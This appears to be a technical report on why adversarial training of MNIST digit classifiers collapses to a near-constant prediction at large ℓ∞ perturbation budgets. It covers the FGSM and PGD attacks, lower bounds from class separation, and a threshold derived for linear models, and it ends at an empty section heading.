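# Perturbation budget and the collapse of adversarial training to a near-constant classifier on MNIST

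## Adversarial training, the perturbation budget and constant predictions

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. The network learns from altered training images, and an attack algorithm chooses each alteration to maximize the network's error. The perturbation budget ε is a fixed limit on how far an image may change. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method works well at small budgets. Past some budget, the same network trained with the same recipe often collapses, meaning that it gives one answer for every image and is right about one time in nine.

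Ordinary training offers little protection against such changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network trained on unaltered digits classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack shifted the pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Pixels and budgets

MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes each as a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Most of these numbers are close to 0 or 1, because the images show light strokes on a black background. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that if one rounds every pixel to black or white, a change of up to 0.3 per pixel can alter at most 6% of the rounded values. At most about 47 of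 the 784 pixels therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

A perturbation δ is a list of 784 numbers, one to add to each pixel. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, whatever the sign:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| over all pixels i

The constraint ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once, each in either direction. At ε = 0.3, the whole background can rise from 0 to 0.3 while the strokes fall from 1 to 0.7. The Euclidean (ℓ2) norm of such a change can reach 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, whereas the ℓ2 budget for MNIST in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) is 1.5. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm is given. On MNIST, ε usually refers to the ℓ∞ norm with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

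### The training objective

A classifier assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct digit. A correct answer at p = 0.9 costs 0.105, and an answer that leaves the correct digit only p = 0.01 costs 4.605. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average of this loss L small. Adversarial training substitutes the worst loss within the budget:

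min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation that increases the loss most while the weights are fixed. The average of this maximum loss is the adversarial loss, which the trainer minimizes by adjusting the weights. If the adversarial loss is close to zero, no attack within the budget can fool the network on more than a few images.

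In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the program attacks the current weights and then makes one ordinary weight update on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, supports this shortcut. It shows that, for smooth functions, a small step against the gradient at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, are not smooth, and attacks find only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their runs.

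### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, solves the attacker's problem in one step. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel i, that is, how fast the loss rises as the pixel brightens. Close to x the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢ δᵢ

Each pixel contributes its own term, so the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

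x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in loss is ε Σ |gᵢ|. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) points out that this is the exact solution of the linear problem. It is only approximate for the real loss. For example, if ε = 0.3 and three pixels have values 0, 0 and 1 and gradients +0.02, −0.5 and −0.001, FGSM moves them to 0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. Most programs then clip the second back to 0. The third pixel moves by the full 0.3 although it hardly affects the loss.

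Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each pixel by a small step α along its sign.
3. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2.

As a formula, with Π for the operation in step 3:

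xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

At ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. These steps can move a pixel at most 0.4, but its allowed interval is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge can't reach the other. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) set the step to 2ε/40 so that every pixel could reach every permitted value.

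PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true adversarial loss, and the accuracy measured under it is an upper bound on true robustness. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, should therefore be reported with both the attack and the budget. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 98.8%. Its accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, which suggests that much worse perturbations, if they exist, are hard to find with gradients.

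Uninformative gradients can also make a network appear more robust than it is, which is called gradient masking. For example, PGD with an ℓ2 budget failed against the same network even at ε = 4.5, but an attack that uses no gradients showed that the network was much more fragile.

### What a constant classifier scores

A constant classifier gives the same ten probabilities for every input, so L(θ, x + δ, y) = L(θ, x, y) for every δ, and the inner maximization cannot increase the loss. Its adversarial loss therefore equals its clean loss, and its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy, for every ε.

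A constant classifier that gives each digit probability 1/10 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.303, on every image. It can lower its average loss very slightly by matching the digit frequencies, which are not quite equal. The training counts in *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (2020) run from 5,421 fives to 6,742 ones. With frequencies πₖ and constant probabilities pₖ, the average loss is −Σ πₖ ln pₖ, which is smallest when pₖ = πₖ. For these counts the minimum is about 2.301.

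The gain of roughly 0.001 is too small to see on a loss curve, but it determines the predicted label. The classifier now assigns the largest probability to the digit 1, so it predicts "1" for every image. The test set contains 1,135 ones, which makes the accuracy 11.35%. Always predicting "7" would score 10.28%, and always predicting "5", the rarest digit, would score 8.92%. If the probabilities were exactly equal, common software would break the tie in favour of the first label, "0", giving an accuracy of 9.80%.

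The constant classifier's loss of 2.301 is easy to beat on clean images but can be hard to beat under attack. For example, a network might withstand the attack on half of the images, giving the correct digit probability 0.9, and fail on the other half, giving it only 0.01. Its robust accuracy is 50%, more than four times that of the constant classifier, but its adversarial loss is (0.105 + 4.605)/2 = 2.355, which is higher than 2.301. The constant classifier is therefore better by the measure that training minimizes. The useful network could lower its loss by being less confident, but that would also move its outputs closer to equal probabilities.

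### Recognizing collapse

The first sign of collapse is in the loss curve. A newly initialized network usually assigns nearly equal probabilities to the ten digits, so the adversarial loss starts near 2.3. It soon drops well below that in a successful run, but in a collapsed run it stays at about 2.30 or returns there after a temporary fall. The curve alone does not prove collapse, because a slow but healthy run can look the same for a while, and the half-robust network above has almost the same loss.

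Accuracy is a more specific sign of a constant classifier, whose clean and robust accuracy both equal the frequency of one digit in the test set. When Sharma and Chen retrained the Mądry network at ε = 0.4, both accuracies were 11.35%. At ε = 0.7, both were 10.28%, the score for always answering "7". Sevens are the second most common digit in the training set, after ones, so a little noise in the last weight updates may be enough to make the network favor sevens.

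Counting the labels the network predicts for the 10,000 test images removes most of the remaining doubt about whether it has collapsed. A working classifier predicts each digit roughly a thousand times, while a collapsed one predicts the same digit for every image.

Even this count can miss some variation, so the term "near-constant" is useful alongside "constant". A network might answer "1" every time while its probability for "1" moves between 0.110 and 0.115 from image to image. Another might give a different label to a few dozen images. Detecting the first case requires measuring how much the output probabilities vary across images. Slight variation still carries some information about the image, which further training may amplify, but training may be unable to make an exactly constant output depend on the image. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues,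 2020) describes a dead layer, in which every ReLU unit outputs zero for every training image. Nothing after that layer depends on the input, and no gradient reaches the layers before it.

### Two other failures

Catastrophic overfitting occurs mainly in training with single-step attacks such as FGSM. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) defines it as an abrupt fall to near-zero robustness during training while clean accuracy remains high. In a run shown in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). The FGSM attack used for training kept failing, so the collapse was not visible in the training loss. *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy under FGSM even rises rapidly during catastrophic overfitting.

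Mądry and colleagues recorded an extreme example on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their smaller FGSM-trained network scored 87.4% on clean images, 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The attacked images had become easier to classify than the originals because FGSM produces such a restricted set of patterns that the network could learn them. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their FGSM-trained networks did poorly on clean images too, so high clean accuracy does not always accompany this failure. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a more reliable sign, and a constant classifier cannot have one. Starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the problem, though Mehouachi and Jabari note that this works less well at larger budgets.

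Successful adversarial training also usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. On MNIST the drop is small. Sharma and Chen measured clean accuracies of 99.38% at ε = 0.1, 99% at 0.2 and 98.16% at 0.3. The drop is much larger on CIFAR10, where *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) lists clean accuracies of 87%, 75% and 33% for models trained at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Even the model trained at 32/255 is not a constant classifier, since its accuracy fell to 16% under attack at that budget.

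### The images, the model class or the optimizer

When the adversarial loss refuses to fall at a large budget, either training has failed to find a good solution or there is none to find. Shaeiri and colleagues posed the question in this form for MNIST. The second possibility itself has two versions, because a solution may be missing altogether or only missing from the kind of model in use. Three quantities separate the cases at a given ε:

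- A_all, the lowest adversarial loss that any classifier could achieve;
- A_model, the lowest that the chosen type of model could achieve with any weights;
- A_trained, the loss that training actually reaches.

The three quantities always satisfy A_all ≤ A_model ≤ A_trained. Nearly every network can represent a constant output, so A_model is at most about 2.301. Collapse means A_trained is stuck at about 2.301, and the cause depends on the values of A_all and A_model.

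If A_all is also about 2.301, the images are the cause. Shaeiri and colleagues give a minimal example with two equally common images of different classes, no more than ε apart, so an attacker can turn each into the other. A classifier that separates them is right on both clean images but wrong on both attacked ones. A constant classifier is right half the time with or without the attack, so it is optimal under attack.

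If A_all is well below 2.301 but A_model is not, the model class causes the collapse, because a robust rule exists but no setting of the weights can express it. Liu and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, a large enough budget always makes a constant prediction optimal. The small networks that Mądry and colleagues saw come to predict a single class may be another example, although a training failure would produce the same behavior.

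If A_model is well below 2.301, the optimizer is the cause, because good weights exist and training does not reach them. Liu and colleagues observed that deep networks trained at large budgets had small gradients early in training and weights that stayed close to their starting point. The most direct evidence for this explanation is a network of the same architecture that reaches a much lower adversarial loss at the same budget, for instance when training starts from weights trained at a smaller budget. One such network rules out both other causes at that budget, if its loss also stays low under attacks stronger than the one used in training.

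## What the MNIST images allow at each budget

A_all, the lowest adversarial loss any classifier could achieve, depends only on the images, their labels and the budget. Finding it requires knowing which images an attacker can make identical.

In the two-image example of Shaeiri and colleagues, the images lie at most ε apart, but an attacker can do damage from twice that distance, because both images can move. If they are up to 2ε apart, each can move to the midpoint, where the classifier has to give one answer for both. Suppose it gives the first label probability p there. The average loss over the two images is then at least

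−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, about 0.693. A constant classifier with equal probabilities achieves this value, so it is optimal at any distance up to 2ε.

If the two clean images are more than ε apart, however, other classifiers can match the constant classifier's adversarial loss. One of them assigns probability 1 to the correct label on each clean image and equal probability to both labels only where the two ranges of attack overlap, so its clean accuracy is 100%. The best classifier must give the same output on both clean images only when they are at most ε apart, as in the original example.

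### A single grey image at 0.5

Every pixel value v between 0 and 1 satisfies |v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can therefore set all 784 pixels of any image to 0.5, which turns every digit into the same grey square. Shaeiri and colleagues mention this attack in passing. Since a classifier must treat all these grey squares identically, the highest possible robust accuracy at this budget is the share of images that show the most common digit.

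Let pₖ be the probability that a classifier gives to digit k on the grey square, and πₖ the frequency of that digit in the training set. When ε is 0.5 or more, an attacker can always choose the grey square, which causes an average loss of −Σ πₖ ln pₖ. A constant classifier that always outputs the probabilities pₖ has the same loss, which cannot fall below 2.301. The worst attack causes at least as much loss as the grey square, so no classifier has an adversarial loss below 2.301. The constant classifier with pₖ = πₖ achieves this value, so A_all is 2.301 for every ε in this range.

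The same attack limits robust accuracy to the share of the most common digit, which is 11.35% of the test set. The classifier gives the grey square one label, and that label is correct only for images of that digit. The constant network that Sharma and Chen obtained at ε = 0.7 scored 10.28%, about one percentage point below this limit.

When ε is below 0.5, the attacker cannot make a black pixel and a white pixel identical. The black pixel can rise only to ε and the white one can fall only to 1 − ε, so a gap of at least 1 − 2ε remains. This minimum gap is 0.4 at ε = 0.3, 0.2 at ε = 0.4 and 0.02 at ε = 0.49. Whether a classifier can still use the gap depends on how the images vary.

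### Two Gaussian classes

Shaeiri and colleagues solved the problem exactly for two simple kinds of data. In their Gaussian model, two equally common classes scatter around two centres with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and the budget limits the ℓ2 norm. The best classifier assigns each point to the nearer centre. If the centres are a distance D apart, its robust error is

Φ( (2ε − D) / 2σ )

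where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The attacker moves each point by ε towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving each centre by ε.

When the centres are D = 4 apart and σ = 1, the error is Φ(−2) = 2.3% without an attack, Φ(−1) = 15.9% at ε = 1 and Φ(0) = 50% at ε = 2, which is half the distance between the centres. For larger ε, the formula gives an error above 50%, so a constant answer is better because it is wrong half of the time.

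The proof by Shaeiri and colleagues assumes that the best robust classifier has a continuous decision boundary. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal had already proved a more general result without this assumption in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). They consider an attacker who shifts all points of a class by the same vector. No classifier can do better against this attacker than the best ordinary classifier does on the shifted classes, and a linear classifier matches that performance against every attacker.

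The shifting argument also covers classes of unequal size. Suppose 90% of the points belong to one class and 10% to the other, again with D = 4 and σ = 1. After the attack, each centre lies 2 − ε from the midpoint. The best boundary between the shifted classes lies ln 9 / (2(2 − ε)) from the midpoint, towards the smaller class. As ε approaches 2, this boundary moves to infinity and the classifier assigns everything to the larger class.

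| ε | Robust error, equal classes | Robust error, 90:10 | Distance of the boundary from the midpoint, 90:10 | Smaller class correct under attack, 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.55 | 92.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 7.0% | 1.10 | 46.1% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 9.9% | 2.20 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | no boundary | 0% |

A classifier that always predicts the larger class has an error of 10% at every budget. At ε = 1.5 the best classifier lowers this error by only about 0.1 percentage points, and under attack it hardly ever recognizes the smaller class. With unequal classes, the best robust classifier can therefore be close to constant at budgets well below the one that lets the attacker merge the two classes completely. MNIST's classes are too similar in size for this effect to be large, since the largest holds 11.2% of the training images and the smallest 9.0%.

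With an ℓ∞ budget, the error under attack depends on how the difference between the classes is spread across the coordinates. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the attacker removes the difference in every coordinate where the class centres lie within ε of their midpoint, and moves the centres ε closer to the midpoint in the others. Suppose the centres differ either in one coordinate, at +2 and −2, or in a hundred coordinates, at +0.2 and −0.2 in each. Both cases have D = 4 and a clean error of 2.3%, but at ε = 0.2 the error is 3.6% in the first case and 50% in the second. MNIST strokes produce large differences in individual coordinates, as in the first case, because black and white pixels differ by the full intensity range.

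### Binary pixels

Shaeiri and colleagues' other model is closer to MNIST. It has two equally common classes, each with a template of black and white pixels. Each pixel in an image matches its class's template with probability ½ + t, independently of the other pixels. Without an attack, the best classifier chooses the class whose template matches the image in more pixels. Only the k pixels where the templates differ affect this choice.

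Under an ℓ∞ attack, the best classifier rounds every pixel to black or white and then applies the same rule. On the 0-to-1 scale, rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5, so the robust error equals the clean error for every ε below 0.5 and is 50% from ε = 0.5 upward. With k = 5 and t = 0.3, the clean error is 5.8%, which is the probability that at most two of the five pixels are copied correctly.

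The sudden jump depends on the norm. Shaeiri and colleagues also consider an attacker who can completely flip a fixed number of pixels. They assume, by symmetry, that the best classifier uses only the number of the k pixels that match a template. In the same example, one flipped pixel raises the best error from 5.8% to 26.3%. With two flipped pixels, choosing the closer template fails on 67.2% of the images, so a constant answer is better.

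The assumptions of independent pixels and a single template per class are unrealistic for handwriting, but only the error formula needs them. If images are exactly black and white, rounding restores them perfectly at any ε below 0.5, regardless of how the pixels depend on each other or how many classes there are. How well rounding works on MNIST therefore depends mainly on how many pixels are grey.

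### Rounding real digits

According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1. Rounding restores all of these when ε is below 0.5. Only pixels between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε can round to the wrong value. These are the 6% mentioned earlier at ε = 0.3, and less than 20% of the image, or about 157 pixels at most, when ε is just below 0.5.

The same work also tests rounding as a defence. The researchers trained an ordinary convolutional network without any attacks and rounded its inputs. An iterated version of FGSM caused at most 11.4% error. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had errors of 6.8% and 10.7% under the two PGD attacks described earlier, so rounding alone gave roughly the same protection as adversarial training. The comparison is approximate because the attacks differ. Rounding also has a zero gradient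 almost everywhere, which can weaken a gradient-based attack.

Rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack reduced the accuracy of both networks to 65%, although rotation alone caused errors on fewer than 5% of the digits. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both networks below 50%. Rounding solves the ℓ∞ problem on MNIST but offers little protection against other changes.

A network does not need a separate rounding step. Two ReLU units per pixel can compute

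( ReLU(x − ε) − ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ) / (1 − 2ε)

which is 0 for every x up to ε and 1 for every x from 1 − ε upward. It therefore removes the attack from every pixel that was originally black or white. The required amplification, 1/(1 − 2ε), is 2.5 at ε = 0.3, 5 at ε = 0.4 and 50 at ε = 0.49. Even a small network can represent this function at the budgets where training fails, although the weights must grow as ε approaches 0.5.

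### Distances between different digits

To find out what any classifier could do, not only one that uses rounding, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distances between differently labelled MNIST images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Their exhaustive search found that the two closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label is 0.812.

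They also proved that if images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on all of them under any attack up to r. This classifier finds the known image nearest to its input and chooses that image's class. An attack of size ε moves an image by at most ε, so the image stays within ε of its own class and at least 2r − ε from any other class. The second distance is larger as long as ε is below r. For the MNIST training set, r is about 0.368, so at ε = 0.3 some classifier has 100% robust accuracy on all 60,000 training images, and its adversarial loss can be as low as zero.

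The 0.368 limit is cautious because it comes from the single closest pair. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports the same minimum distance between digit classes, with an average of 0.927 and a maximum of 0.988. Using the average, overlap begins only at an ε of about 0.46. In a set of 10,000 MNIST images, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found no two images of different digits closer than 0.88, which allows perfect robustness on those images for any ε below 0.44. These distances would shrink further if more digits were collected, because larger sets contain more pairs and therefore closer ones.

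### Why a few overlaps do not justify a constant answer

At ε = 0.4 an attacker can make two images identical if they are up to 0.8 apart. The closest pair of training images with different labels is within that distance, so a classifier must fail on at least one of the two. It can still classify every image correctly under attack if that image has no differently labelled neighbour within 2ε. A constant answer is right on 11.2% of the training images, so it can have the best robust accuracy only if at least 88.8% of the images have such a neighbour. Even that would not be enough, because a classifier can usually get one image of each overlapping pair right.

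For two classes, Bhagoji and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate the lowest possible robust error exactly. They link two images of different classes whenever the distance between them is at most 2ε, then find the largest set of links in which no image appears twice. Each linked pair in this set causes at least one error, and a classical theorem on matchings guarantees that some classifier makes only one error per pair. With n images per class and m pairs, the lowest possible robust error is therefore m/(2n). For n = 2,000, a hundred pairs would give an error of 2.5%, and an error of 50% would require pairing every image of one class with a different image of the other. The general version uses optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a move between two images is 0 if the attacker can make them identical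 and 1 otherwise.

When the method was applied to 2,000 threes and 2,000 sevens from the MNIST training set, the lowest possible error under ℓ∞ attacks was almost always zero, except at ε = 0.5, where it was one half. The real digits therefore behave much like the binary-pixel model.

The ℓ2 results were less extreme and could be compared with the results of adversarial training. A small convolutional network with 99.9% clean accuracy on this task always had a higher robust error than the limit, and the gap grew with the budget. Adversarial training no longer converged above an ℓ2 budget of 3.8. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect this is because too many attacked images then lie close to the decision boundary.

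Finding the best classifier is harder with many classes. Shaeiri and colleagues proved that it is then NP-hard in general, even when the data distribution is fully known, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof starts from a known hard problem about graphs, in which links join pairs of nodes. Each node becomes an image with its own label, and linked images lie exactly ε apart. The attacks in the proof turn an image into one of its neighbours, so an image is safe only if the classifier gives its label to all its neighbours as well. Two safe images must therefore be at least three links apart, and finding the largest set of such nodes is NP-hard. This result concerns the worst case, but when overlaps are as rare as they are on MNIST at ε = 0.4, one can estimate the answer without solving the general problem.

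Limits on robust accuracy answer only part of the question, because collapse concerns the cross-entropy loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the earlier limits to this loss and to any number of classes. In its formulation, each image x has a number ψ(x), which can be read as the probability the classifier still gives the correct label under the worst attack. The best classifier minimizes the average of −ln ψ(x), subject to the condition that if an attacker can turn several images with different labels into the same image, their ψ values add up to at most 1.

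A few cases show what this implies for MNIST:

- An image that overlaps with no other digit can have ψ = 1 and a loss of zero.
- In an isolated pair, each image gets ψ = ½ and a loss of 0.693.
- If ten images, one of each digit, can all become the same image, each gets ψ = 1/10 and a loss of 2.303.

An ℓ∞ attacker can move ten images, one from each class, to the same point if every two of them are within 2ε of each other. This is because the region the attacker can reach around each image is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and such boxes all share a common point if every two of them overlap. The best loss would come close to that of a constant classifier only if nearly all of the images belonged to such groups of ten. If each image's box overlapped with just one other, from another class, the best loss would be 0.693.

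Yang and colleagues measured distances that allow a rough estimate of A_all at ε = 0.4. Among about 540 million pairs of a test image and a differently labelled training image, none is closer than 0.8. The training set contains about 1.6 billion differently labelled pairs. If the two sets are alike, probably no more than about ten of these pairs are closer than 0.8. Even a thousand separate pairs this close would raise the lowest possible loss to only 2,000 × 0.693 / 60,000 = 0.023. A_all at ε = 0.4 is therefore close to zero on the training images, at most about a hundredth of the constant classifier's loss.

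### Using the limits to interpret a training run

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the training images, so limits computed from those images apply to it directly. At ε = 0.4, these limits rule out the images as the reason the network that Sharma and Chen retrained became constant. The cause must be the model class or the optimizer. Other networks do learn at this budget from a different starting point, which suggests that the cause is the optimizer.

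At ε = 0.5 or more, the best possible loss is 2.301, so a much lower loss means that the attack is too weak. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network at ε = 0.5 that kept 80% accuracy under the training attack. A PGD attack with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations reduced its accuracy to 30%. Since no classifier can exceed 11.35% robust accuracy on the test set at this budget, even the stronger attack must have missed successful perturbations for many images.

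The limits are much less informative for new images, because a classifier can satisfy them by memorizing the training set. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs a two-layer network whose units compute ℓ∞ distances to stored images. With one hidden unit per training image, the network is provably correct on the whole training set at a budget of half the class separation. On MNIST this would take 60,000 hidden units.

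Such a network in effect gives each image the label of the nearest training image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* reports that this rule, using the ℓ∞ norm, classifies only 21.08% of the MNIST test images correctly. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel, so two sevens with slightly displaced strokes can be almost 1 apart, as far as a seven and a three.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, study a theoretical model in which each class is a low-dimensional surface in the space of images. A fully robust boundary exists whenever ε is smaller than the distance from these surfaces to the set of points equally close to two classes. Even when such a boundary exists, they found simple settings in which adversarial training needs far more data than other methods to find a robust boundary.

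Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* that, for two classes and an unrestricted classifier, the best robust boundary stays within a constant times √ε of the ordinary best boundary, or a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth enough. This is encouraging for small budgets, but the constants depend on the data, so the theorem does not locate a budget at which the classifier becomes constant. The finite-sample version also requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) images, where d is the number of pixels and C is between 1.5 and 3. For d = 784 and ε = 0.3, that is at least about 10^615 images.

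The distance between classes is not enough to determine which training budget will work best. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) compared the best budget with a value derived from class separation, using random corruptions of the input. The best budget was about twice that value on a two-dimensional data set, but less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

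## The exact budget at which a linear classifier becomes constant

A robust rule exists for MNIST images at budgets such as 0.4, but a given type of model may be unable to express it. This is clearest for linear classifiers, where one can calculate the budget at which the best solution ignores the image. At that budget, the lowest adversarial loss that any weights can achieve, A_model, equals the loss of a constant classifier.

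### The loss after the worst attack

The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and predicts the class from the sign of the total, w·x + b. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

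The attacker wants the margin to be as low as possible. Moving pixel i by the full ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, so the worst attack lowers it by ε Σ|wᵢ|. The sum Σ|wᵢ| is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁. The adversarial loss is therefore the average over the images of

ln( 1 + exp( −y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁ ) )

FGSM finds this attack exactly. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) gives the same formula for any convex, decreasing loss and for budgets in other norms. For example, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the attack lowers every margin by 0.35. If an image has a margin of 1, its margin falls to 0.65 and its loss rises from 0.313 to 0.420.

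The formula resembles an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss, as in Lasso regression. Both discourage large weights and tend to make many of them exactly zero. However, the ordinary penalty raises the loss by λ per unit of ‖w‖₁ regardless of how well the classifier performs. In the adversarial loss, the ℓ1 norm is inside the exponential, so it raises the loss for each image at a rate of ε times the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class under attack. This rate is ε/2 at zero weights, but less than 0.01ε for an image whose margin after the attack is 5.

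If some weights keep every margin positive under attack, scaling them up drives the adversarial loss towards zero, whereas an ordinary penalty on the weights would eventually stop the growth. For two Gaussian classes, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi showed that such weights exist with high probability if the number of training examples per parameter is below a threshold that depends on the budget, the norm used to measure it and the shape of the classes.

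### The slope at zero weights

The adversarial loss is convex in the weights and bias, so any local minimum is also a global one. Zero weights are therefore optimal exactly when no small step away from them lowers the loss. The following derivation for the logistic loss is original to this report, but a published result for regression gives the same threshold.

Suppose the two classes are equally common. At w = 0 and b = 0, both classes have probability ½ on every image and the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. If the weights now move a short distance in a direction v, the average loss changes at the rate

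½ [ ε‖v‖₁ − ½ v·(μ₊ − μ₋) ]

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average images of the two classes. The first term is the damage from the attack and the second is the gain from telling the classes apart. A small change in the bias has no effect at this order, because it helps one class as much as it hurts the other.

Each pixel contributes separately to this rate. Giving weight to pixel i lowers the loss only if half the difference between the class means at that pixel is greater than ε. Zero weights are therefore optimal exactly when

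ε ≥ ½ max |μ₊,ᵢ − μ₋,ᵢ| over all pixels i

For example, suppose the class means differ most at a pixel where they are 0.8 and 0.1. The threshold is (0.8 − 0.1)/2 = 0.35. At ε = 0.3, the slope for this pixel is ½(0.3 − 0.35) = −0.025, so a small weight lowers the loss. At ε = 0.4, the slope is +0.025, so a small weight raises the loss, and because the loss is convex, a larger weight raises it too. At the threshold, the attacker can shift both class means to 0.45, removing the difference between them.

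The threshold does not depend on how images vary within each class, or on the class sizes if the bias can match them. With unequal classes, the best constant classifier sets b to output the class frequencies, and the same calculation there gives the same condition. This agrees with the earlier example of two Gaussian classes in a 90:10 ratio, where the best boundary moved to infinity only when ε reached half the distance between the centres.

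The formula ignores clipping. Clipping weakens the attack, because a black pixel cannot become darker, so it can only raise the threshold. With clipping, zero weights are optimal once, at every pixel, the mean of the brighter class after the attacker darkens its images is no higher than the mean of the darker class after the attacker brightens its images. If the pixel in the example is always pure black or pure white, the threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.41. The threshold can never exceed 0.5, because of the grey-square attack.

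### Ten classes

With ten classes, each digit k has its own weights wₖ and bias, which produce a score sₖ. The cross-entropy loss on an image of digit y is the logarithm of Σ exp(sⱼ − s_y), summed over all ten digits j. The average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average, so this loss is never less than

ln 10 + (s̄ − s_y)

where s̄ is the average of the ten scores. An attack can raise s̄ − s_y by ε‖w̄ − w_y‖₁, where w̄ is the average of the ten weight vectors. Write uₖ = wₖ − w̄ for the part of each digit's weights that distinguishes it from the average. If the digits are equally common, the average adversarial loss is at least

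ln 10 + (1/10) Σₖ [ ε‖uₖ‖₁ − uₖ·μₖ ]

For each pixel, the ten values in uₖ add up to zero. The most efficient way to use a pixel is to give a positive weight to the digit whose mean is brightest there and an equal negative weight to the digit whose mean is darkest. Per unit of ℓ1 norm, this gains half the difference between the two means, and the attack costs ε. The sum therefore cannot be negative if

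ε ≥ ½ max ( brightest class mean − darkest class mean ) over all pixels

Zero weights have a loss of exactly ln 10, so they are optimal at these budgets. They are not optimal at smaller budgets, because the lower bound is accurate to first order for small weights and the efficient choice just described makes the sum negative. For example, if the ten means at the most variable pixel range from 0.05 to 0.85, the threshold is 0.40 regardless of the other eight means. As with two classes, unequal class sizes don't change the threshold if the biases can match the class frequencies. The loss at the threshold is then 2.301, the same as for the best constant classifier. This derivation is also original, and it ignores clipping.

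On MNIST the threshold is probably not far below 0.5. Nearly every 1 has ink in the middle of the image and nearly every 0 does not, so the class means there should differ by almost the full pixel range. But a linear classifier could lose most of its ability to tell digits apart at budgets well below the one that makes its output exactly constant. Just below the threshold, only a few pixels offer any gain, and they mainly separate 1s from 0s. Pairs such as 4s and 9s, whose average images are more alike, should have a lower two-class threshold.

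### The theorem of Liu and colleagues

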